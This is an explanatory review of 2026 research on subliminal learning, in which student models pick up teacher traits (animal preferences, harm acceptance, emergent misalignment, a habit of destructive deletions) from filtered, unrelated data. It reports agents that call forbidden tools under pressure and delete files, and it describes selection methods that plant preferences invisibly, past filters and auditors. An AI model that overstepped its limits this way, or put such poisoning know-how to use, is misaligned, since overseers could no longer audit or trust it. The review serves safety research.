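If a trait survives the filtering of ordinary answers, the filter may have missed faint traces of it. Lists of numbers are a stricter test because they contain no opinions, advice or mentions of animals. Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning works even through such lists. In most later experiments, the effect is strong when teacher and student share the same base model and weak or absent when they do not.

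### The number experiment

The teacher is usually an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. One such prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Researchers show the teacher a few numbers, ask it to continue the list, and discard any reply that isn't just numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining prompts and replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask the copy for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

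In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 such lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The model named the cat in 2.0% of its answers before training and in 67.7% afterward, averaged over six runs. The runs varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%. The team also had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the lists for hidden references, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives or character codes that spell "cat", so a simple code is an unlikely explanation.

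Students also express the preference when responding to everyday requests, such as telling a short story. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) counted how often students mentioned the animal in these responses, in addition to asking for one-word answers. They recommend using both tests because many students answer the direct question with "Qwen", the model's own name, but still mention the animal elsewhere.

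The system prompt can also affect how often an inherited trait appears. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's default system prompt while training a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. An auditor who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss most of an inherited preference.

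### Why the shared starting point matters

A short calculation explains why training on unrelated data can move a student towards its teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, present it as the core of the proof by Cloud and colleagues. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that training on some trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount *D*. The Jacobian *J* is a table showing how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes by one unit. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs *z* have then changed by

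$$z(\theta_0 + D) - z(\theta_0) \approx JD$$

The student starts at θ<sub>0</sub> and trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, its gradient at the start is −*J*<sup>⊤</sup>*JD*. The student's weights move against the gradient, so with a learning rate η the first step *s* is

$$s = \eta\, J^{\top}JD, \qquad D^{\top}s = \eta\,(JD)^{\top}(JD) = \eta\,\lVert JD\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

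The product of *D* and *s* is a squared length, which cannot be negative. So whatever the training inputs are, the first step may have no component in the teacher's direction, but it never has one in the opposite direction.

If the teacher acquired the trait in a single small training step, its weight change is *D* = −ε*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss for the trait and ε is positive. The student's step *s* then changes the student's trait loss by about *g*<sup>⊤</sup>*s* = −*D*<sup>⊤</sup>*s*/ε, which is zero or less. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore slightly strengthens the trait in the student or leaves it unchanged.

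For example, take a model with two weights and one output, with *J* = (1, 1) and *D* = (1, 0). The teacher's output rises by *JD* = 1. The student's step is η(1, 1), and its product with *D* is η, which is positive. The step moves the student's first weight in the same direction as the teacher's. It also moves the second weight, which did not change in the teacher, because the output does not show which weight caused the rise. With η = 0.5, the student's weights change by (0.5, 0.5), so it acquires half of the teacher's change in the first weight. Its output then matches the teacher's exactly, and training stops.

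Suppose instead that the student has a different base, with a Jacobian of (−1, 1), and that its output starts at the same value as the teacher's did. It must still raise its output by 1, so its step is η(−1, 1), and the product with *D* is −η. This student also learns to match the output perfectly, but it moves away from the teacher's change. Another base might have a Jacobian of (1, −1), which would make the product positive again, so transfer between different bases is possible but not guaranteed.

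Language model training compares probabilities instead of raw outputs, which adds a weighting between *J*<sup>⊤</sup> and *J*, but this weighting cannot make the product negative. When the student is trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher, the result holds on average over many samples.

### Beyond the first step

The calculation describes one small step from the shared start. That step changes the student's weights and Jacobian, so the argument doesn't guarantee that later steps will point the same way. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the analysis to a teacher that has taken many training steps. One component of the student's update still favours the teacher's task, but the exact guarantee no longer holds because the weights change and other training examples also affect the update.

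Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee a stronger trait. In the two-weight example, suppose a trait's strength is the first weight minus twice the second. The teacher's change of (1, 0) raises it by 1, but the student's change of (0.5, 0.5) lowers it by 0.5. This can happen when the teacher's change no longer follows the trait's gradient, which is likely after long training.

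Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the argument in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student recognized 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it had never seen a digit in training.

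The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But when the researchers removed this small component from every update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the three outputs just as well. In this network, a slight alignment repeated over many steps was therefore enough to teach the task.

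The outputs that the student imitates must also contain some information about the trait. If *JD* is zero, the first step is zero too, even with identical starting weights. Zhang and Chen trained teachers that classified digits normally but confused trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The students started from the same weights as their teachers and imitated only the digit outputs. In small convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a narrow network with a simpler design, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as its teacher. Zhang and Chen also used extra outputs and noise, as Kitkana and Arora did, and found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting weights.

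### A direction inside the model

The calculation doesn't apply directly to the usual number experiment. A system prompt changes the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so *D* is zero. Blank and colleagues' explanation of this case centres on steering vectors, which are directions that shift a model's behaviour when added to its activations (the numbers it computes between its input and its output).

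To find the teacher's vector, the researchers ran the model on number prompts twice, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations. To find the student's vector, they compared the trained student with the untrained model, using the neutral prompt for both. The two vectors grew more similar during training, but the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

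Similar vectors could be a side effect of training, so the researchers also tested whether each vector was necessary and sufficient for the preference:

| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector necessary? | Remove it while the teacher, still with its cat prompt, writes the numbers | The new student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Is the teacher's vector sufficient? | Add it to a model without the cat prompt while that model writes the numbers | The new student acquires a clear preference |
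| Is the student's vector necessary? | Reset the trained student's activations along it to those of the untrained model | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Is the student's vector sufficient? | Add it to the untrained model | The preference rises significantly |

These results are strong for a simple explanation, but they leave part of the effect unexplained. In Qwen, adding the student's vector did not reproduce the full preference, and removing it did not eliminate the preference. The team also chose layers and strengths separately for different tests, which makes it easier to find a vector that works.

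According to Blank and colleagues, a preference can pass through numbers because one vector has two effects. It makes the model favour cats when the subject is animals, and it shifts the model's choice of numbers in meaningless ways specific to that model. Filtering removes signs of the first effect but not the second. Adding the cat vector to the untrained model, without the cat prompt, made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, closing about 32% of the gap between the loss without the prompt and the loss with it. A student can therefore reduce its loss on the numbers by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

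Preferences for some animals fail to transfer because those animals' vectors have little effect on what the model prefers. Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for 16 animals and found that students mostly acquired preferences for the animals whose vectors changed the untrained model's answers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers ever produced the preference. Peacocks were an exception at first, but the preference for them transferred when training lasted ten passes through the data instead of two. Students also learnt random vectors from a teacher's numbers without acquiring any recognizable trait. So a student may learn the teacher's internal change without showing it in its own behaviour.

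Other studies only partly support this account. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on numbers to interpret the text prompts of an image generator. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often. A constant shift in the student accounted for much of the change in how it represented images, which is consistent with a steering vector. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied Pythia-160M, a small base model, and found that how strongly each teacher preferred the animal predicted how much of the preference the student would acquire. Adding the effect of the teacher's steering vector did not improve the prediction.

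### Optimizers, adapters and the amount of data

Blank and colleagues found transfer only under certain training methods, and one condition was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Students trained with Adam acquired the preference, but those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not, even when both reached a similar loss. SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam also adjust the size of each weight's change according to that weight's recent gradients.

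The team traced this to a small share of weights with very large gradients. Under SGD, these gradients dominate the updates, so the small, consistent push towards the teacher's vector has little effect. When the researchers used Adam for one pass, saved its adjustments and applied them in a new run with SGD, the preference transferred.

The second condition was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each table of weights. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights without this limit, produced no animal preference in any of the three models Blank and colleagues tried. When they gave the teacher a steering vector instead of a system prompt, full fine-tuning did pass on traits such as a pirate's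 way of speaking, but less strongly than LoRA.

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at very low and very high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues later showed that the weakness at low ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

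Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference once the students had enough data. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat only 3% of the time, while a rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training transferred the preference strongly. Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes through the same 10,000 lists had much less effect than two passes through 25,800 different ones. Over 4,500 training steps, SGD also transferred the preference with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 repeated ones.

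Adaptive optimizers and LoRA make subliminal learning easier, but neither is necessary. Tang and colleagues found that traits still transferred in Pythia-160M when they used SGD with full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues think that the preference is a simple change that helps to fit all the lists at once. A student with a lot of freedom and little data can memorize the lists instead. Restricting the student or giving it more lists makes memorizing harder. In support of this explanation, a rank-256 student trained on only 10,000 lists acquired the preference when large weight changes were penalized, but barely did otherwise.

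The team reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so these comparisons show how strong the effect can become. They also tested simple preferences, and more complex traits may need higher ranks. Developers face a practical problem because the same dataset can be almost harmless in one training run and transfer a clear preference in another.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

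Steering vectors describe the change inside the student, while two other explanations focus on the tokens in the training data. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, attributes the transfer to token entanglement, where raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of certain unrelated ones. Prompting a teacher to love owls makes the word "owl" more likely, which also makes some numbers more likely. Training a student on those numbers might then raise the probability of "owl".

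The blog post *Was it owl a dream* explains why a word like "owl" can be linked to an unrelated number. A model has far more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Each token's score is the dot product of its direction with the model's activation. If "owl" has the direction (1, 0) and a number has the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the score of "owl" by 1 and the score of the number by 0.6.

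Two papers give indirect evidence that accidental links of this kind matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became much stronger, although the noise hardly changed the model's preferences. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the arrangement of the tokens' directions predicted which letters would transfer most strongly.

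But entangled tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because traits still transferred when Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed those tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that if training only made the word "cat" more likely, the student should also name it as its least favourite animal, which it never does.

Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. At most positions in a list of numbers, a cat-loving teacher and a dog-loving teacher would write the same number, so only the rare positions where they differ can steer the student toward a particular animal. The preference still transferred when the researchers trained students on these positions alone, and it weakened when they left these positions out of the loss.

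Later measurements also showed that a few tokens matter far more than the rest. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under a prompt about loving owls and under a neutral one. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference in a sequence. In the study of answer letters, leaving divergence tokens out of the loss cut the shift in Qwen2.5-7B to a quarter of its original size, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

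The order of the numbers may matter more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, so a slight excess of certain numbers was often enough to transfer the trait. In OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies sharply reduced the transfer.

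The three explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. Divergence tokens show where the teacher's trait affects the text. Entanglement offers a reason why a preference for owls would affect numbers. The steering vector describes what the student learns from those numbers, and it best explains why the preference appears in stories and full sentences as well as in one-word answers.

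### Changing a preference without a teacher

A model can acquire a preference from numbers that no teacher generated. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (November 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with ones drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 999. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 20,000 lists of these numbers. They then estimated how much each number in the lists would push the trained model towards or away from naming a chosen animal as its favourite. They next trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss.

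Before training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. This rose to 80% after training that ignored the 27% of numbers that pushed the model most strongly away from elephants. Ignoring the numbers that pushed it most strongly towards elephants reduced the rate to almost zero, and ignoring numbers at random left it at 18–21%. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

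The preference must have come from the selection, since the numbers themselves were random. The first-order calculation suggests this could happen because each number pushes the student slightly towards or away from elephants. Over the full set these pushes roughly cancel, but they no longer do when the numbers that push one way are left out. Long and Paulo describe their results as preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

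The influence was also spread more widely than one might expect from the research on divergence tokens. The researchers ranked the numbers by their estimated push and ignored one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they ignored the most favourable tenth to 50% when they ignored the least favourable. When they calculated the ranking from the untrained model, ignoring the least favourable numbers raised the rate only to 25–28%, so this estimate missed most of the possible effect.

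Selection can work on ordinary text too. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues developed logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested. It uses an existing dataset in which each prompt *x* has a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*. A model scores each pair by how much a system prompt *s*, such as "You really love owls", shifts it towards the preferred answer:

$$w = \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid x, s)}{\pi(b \mid x, s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)}$$

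Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the system prompt and three times as likely with it, the score is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train the student to favour the preferred answers. The student can then acquire the preference for owls, even though the scoring model wrote none of the text. Reading each answer for signs of a biased author would not reveal this influence, because the bias lies in which answers the dataset includes.

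### When the base models differ

Most attempts to pass a preference through numbers between different models have failed. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers by training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers. None of the six students clearly acquired its teacher's preference. Models from the same family but of different sizes did no better. Numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that preferred cats raised the rate of cat preference by 65.7 percentage points in a student with the same base model, but changed it by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in Qwen students of other sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

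A skill also failed to pass to a student with a different base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. One student with the same base as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy at letter counting, 32.5 points above the base model. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student of a clean teacher. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

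Tang and colleagues nevertheless found that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used small base models that differ in known ways, such as the random weights before pretraining or the order of the pretraining data. Only the pairs in the first row of this table have the same base. The second column counts students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the third gives the typical increase among those students alone:

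| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

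Chance cannot explain these results, but the increases between different models are usually small. Tang and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer between different OLMo models was also weak, but the training did little damage. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between different base models. Individual failed attempts, like those of Blank and colleagues, therefore don't rule out an effect under other settings.

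Some reports of strong transfer between models involve data that is not really unrelated to the trait. Andrew Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher to love a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while it answered ordinary instructions. They removed every answer that appeared to refer to the subject, but students from other model families still acquired the preference, an effect they called phantom transfer. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces in the data that people and language models could often identify by reading it. In one obvious case, a teacher prompted to love Catholicism compared a homework assignment to "a thorny crown". Phantom transfer is therefore more like students picking up Gemini's habits from ordinary answers than like students learning traits from numbers.

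On-policy distillation can also pass traits between models with different bases. Tang and colleagues had students continue passages of general text while a teacher with a preference for bears supplied its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. They removed any text that mentioned bears, but the preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a separate comparison of small models, students with the same base as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

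Although the training text did not mention bears, the students could still learn from the probability that the teacher gave to the word "bear" at each position. To test how much this mattered, the researchers computed the loss on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then excluded animal names from it. Between models with the same base, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter version.

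## Teachers that accept harm or misbehave

Preferences for owls or cats are convenient to study because they are harmless and easy to measure. Misaligned tendencies depend more on judgement, such as how much risk to other people a model will accept to reach its goal. In 2026 several teams built teachers with such tendencies and tested whether students would acquire them from data with no harmful content.

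### Correct science answers from a harm-accepting teacher

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to complete the same 22 first-person statements with opposite endings. One statement begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learnt to say that it holds the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting version learnt to say that two percent is low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers also pushed each model's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn its own ending strongly enough to produce it despite this push.

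A third version, the control, completed 22 statements about neutral matters, such as whether to record distances in metres or feet. It was needed because, in an earlier pilot, training a model to agree or disagree with statements about personality shifted it towards accepting harm, and a control with irrelevant statements reproduced 68% of that shift.

The researchers measured the trait with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its operational goal and the safety of people. In one scenario, faster routes would halve a fleet's delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the safer option. Harm avoidance was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting version, 56.3% for the harm-avoiding version and 48.6% for the control.

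The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained the students on correct answers to these. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. All three students had different base models from the teacher:

| Student | Harm avoidance before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two altered teachers |
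|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |

Tang and Yen call this effect imprinting. The original teacher acts as the clean-teacher control, and the table shows why it is needed. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm slightly more often than it had before distillation, so a developer who compared only these two figures would see a small improvement. But it scored almost 17 points lower than the Granite student of the original teacher.

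The gaps for Qwen2.5-7B and Granite are each the largest from three training runs. The other two runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite, so the three-run averages are 23.2 and 19.6. The gaps were in the same direction and statistically significant in every run.

Some of the extra harm avoidance was general caution. ManagerBench also includes scenarios where only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to carry on. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher carried on in 85.4% of these, compared with 95.3% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

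### Weaker transfer from Mistral and no clear effect on refusals

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Its two versions differed in harm avoidance by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers' 31.4, but the gap between their students was only 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite. The Qwen2.5-7B gap was also reversed, with the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoiding harm more often than the student of the original Mistral model. The strength of a teacher's trait therefore does not reliably predict how much of it a student will acquire. Ministral-8B's gap was small even though Mistral also developed its teacher. The study did not isolate the cause of these differences.

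HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model complies with harmful requests, showed no consistent difference between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. This is unsurprising because the teachers hardly differed on these tests. The two Qwen versions complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the HarmBench requests. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether refusal habits can transfer, but they show that a model can become more likely to endanger people without becoming more likely to answer harmful requests, a change that an auditor who tested only refusals would miss.

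A test of tool use gave a less certain result. In PropensityBench, an agent's permitted tool keeps failing while pressure to finish the task increases, and a forbidden tool is available. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher called it in 74.7% of scenarios where they used any tool, compared with 68.1% for students of the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 30.6% and 25.5%. The Granite difference depends on how unfinished scenarios are scored, and the Qwen2.5-7B students often called no tool.

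### What in the answers carries the trait

Correct solutions to science problems leave little room for opinions about harm, so Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens. They counted a position only if the token in the answer was the most likely one for the teacher that wrote it and the other teacher's most likely token was different. About 2% of positions met this condition.

Most of the frequent divergence tokens were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting marks, and none of the 40 most frequent for either teacher referred to harm or safety, so a filter that searched for suspicious words would find nothing to remove. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on its context. "How" was one in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

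The researchers then trained new students on the same answers but excluded the divergence tokens from the loss. As a control, they excluded an equal number of random positions where the teachers agreed. The table gives the gap in harm avoidance between students of the two altered teachers:

| Student | Nothing excluded | Random positions excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
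| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

Compared with excluding tokens at random, excluding divergence tokens removed 64% of the gap for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. The Granite result is stronger evidence because the gap for Qwen2.5-7B fell by 7.5 points, less than the 9 points by which it varied between training runs.

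The remaining gap was still significant in both students, whereas excluding divergence tokens largely stops transfer through lists of numbers. One possible reason is that the definition of a divergence token considers only each teacher's first choice. The teachers sampled their answers from their probabilities, so they might also differ in how often they wrote their second or third choice, and excluding divergence tokens would not remove those differences.

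Rewriting the answers did not remove the trait either. Before any distillation, each of the three student models paraphrased all the teachers' answers, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the final result. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The gap was 26.5 points when Granite rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.7 when Ministral-8B rewrote them for another copy of itself.

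A model that paraphrases the teacher's answers can also change how they affect the student. The teacher's original answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 10 points, but after Ministral-8B paraphrased them, they lowered it by 14.5 points. Developers who use a second model to clean their data therefore have to check that model too.

The paraphrases were fairly conservative, which may explain why so much of the trait survived. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, over 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the text. Between 63% and 66% of these words were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words. Heavier rewriting might remove more of the trait.

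### When the teacher only scores the student's answers

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation with Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, using the same questions. A Qwen3-32B teacher scored only the tokens the student sampled. Granite divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, so they compared the two models' probabilities over short stretches of text whose boundaries matched in both.

The trait still transferred, though less strongly. Averaged over three runs, harm avoidance in Qwen2.5-7B was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one, a gap of 7.4 points. In Granite the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%, a gap of 9.1 points. With the original teacher, Qwen2.5-7B's figure was 35.5%, so almost all of its gap came from the harm-accepting teacher.

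These gaps are less than half the average gaps from training on the teacher's text, but the two experiments also used different learning rates and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy distillation is safer. Granite's accuracy on new science questions fell below its starting level in all nine on-policy runs, so it acquired some of the teacher's attitude to harm without the improvement that distillation was meant to bring.

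### How misalignment spreads across tasks and subjects

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start misbehaving on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this misalignment a student acquires under each form of distillation.

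They prepared twelve sets of bad answers by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Each teacher was a copy of an ordinary chat model fine-tuned on one set, and its student started as another copy of the original chat model. For sequence and logit distillation, the teacher wrote five answers to each of 240 prompts on varied subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any answers it did not rate safe and coherent enough. For on-policy distillation, the student answered the same prompts, and the teacher scored only the tokens the student sampled.

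The researchers then tested the students on all twelve combinations of subject and task. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful, false or unhelpful enough to count as misaligned but still made sense:

| Model | Teachers | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
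| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

In this study, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than sequence distillation, the opposite of what Tang and Yen's figures suggest. The teachers and students shared a base model, and the team tuned the learning rate for each method, which Tang and Yen did not do. Either difference might explain the conflict.

Filtering out bad answers did not reduce the misalignment in on-policy training. Askin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove unsafe or incoherent answers before the student learnt from them, to test whether the teacher's scores were reinforcing bad answers that the student occasionally wrote by chance. The filter discarded 15–20% of the answers, but Llama students reached 39.6% misalignment with it and 39.3% without it. The teacher's scores on acceptable answers were therefore enough to change how the student behaved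 elsewhere.

Students misbehaved more often on requests that shared their teacher's training task than on requests that shared only its subject. In one logit distillation run, a Llama teacher trained on bad medical advice produced a student that misbehaved on 85.8% of requests for medical advice and 63.5% for financial advice, but only 18.0% for medical summaries. Part of the difference is that summaries leave less room for harm, since even the student of a teacher trained on bad medical summaries misbehaved on only 30.8% of them. But that student also misbehaved on only 26.2% of requests for medical advice, despite the shared subject.

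The subject still has some influence. A Qwen3-14B student whose teacher had learnt to give bad medical tutoring misbehaved on 74.8% of requests for medical advice, compared with 45.2% of requests for financial tutoring. Advice and tutoring are similar tasks, since both can tell the user directly what to do. The team also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, so that they could vary task similarity and subject similarity separately. Task similarity had the larger effect in that model. An auditor who knows that a teacher gives bad medical advice should therefore test the student's advice on other subjects as well as its other medical answers.

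### Separating the teacher from the text

In logit distillation, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities. In an experiment by Askin and colleagues, the pattern of misbehaviour came mainly from the model that supplied the probabilities. They had a Qwen3-14B teacher trained on bad medical tutoring supply probabilities for text by a model trained on bad sports summaries. The student misbehaved on 61.5% of requests for medical tutoring, close to the 65.2% it reached when the teacher also wrote the text. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 5.0%.

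The training prompts had more influence on how much misalignment passed to the student. On tests of medical and sports advice and critique, the original Llama model misbehaved in 6.7% of its answers. Logit distillation raised this to 71.5% with the varied prompts but only to 31.8% with mathematics problems, even though the mathematics data contained over six times as many answers. In a smaller run, the team replaced the teacher's mathematics answers with the reference solutions supplied with the problems. A student trained on the misaligned teacher's probabilities for this clean text still misbehaved in 21.8% of its answers.

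The researchers also reversed the experiment, distilling misaligned Llama students from the original, aligned model. With the varied prompts, the students' misalignment rate on four tests fell from 75.3% to 0.4%. It fell to 3.3% even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had originally misaligned the students. The prompts and the distillation procedure therefore do not cause misalignment unless the teacher is misaligned.

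The experiments covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and every teacher was a copy of its student's base model with extra training. The results therefore don't show whether such broad misalignment would pass as easily to an unrelated student.

### Agents that learn to delete things

An agent model works by calling tools, such as commands that search a database or archive a file. Developers can train a cheaper agent on records of a more capable one's actions, and an obvious precaution is to remove any unsafe actions first. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested how well this precaution works.

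The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the correct response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "clean". They trained a student with the same base model on the remaining plans. The prompts still listed destructive tools among those available, but the filter was meant to remove every example of their use.

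The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the model could delete something or take a milder action. In the first version, the model only wrote a plan. In the second, it called tools one at a time in a simulated system and saw each result, so it could investigate before acting. Two control students helped separate the effect of the teacher's habit from other effects of distillation. One learnt from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

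| Model | Plan only: destructive action first | Simulated system: destructive action first | Simulated system: something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

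The controls show that part of the rise in the plan-only test came from the teachers' planning style. All the trained teachers wrote brief plans with about one tool call, whereas the original model usually made several. A student that copies this style commits at once to an action, which is sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate first, both controls chose a destructive action almost as rarely as the original model. The student of the deleting teacher still chose one 20 points more often than the student of the reversible-action teacher, and this gap measures what it inherited better than the rise in the plan-only test does.

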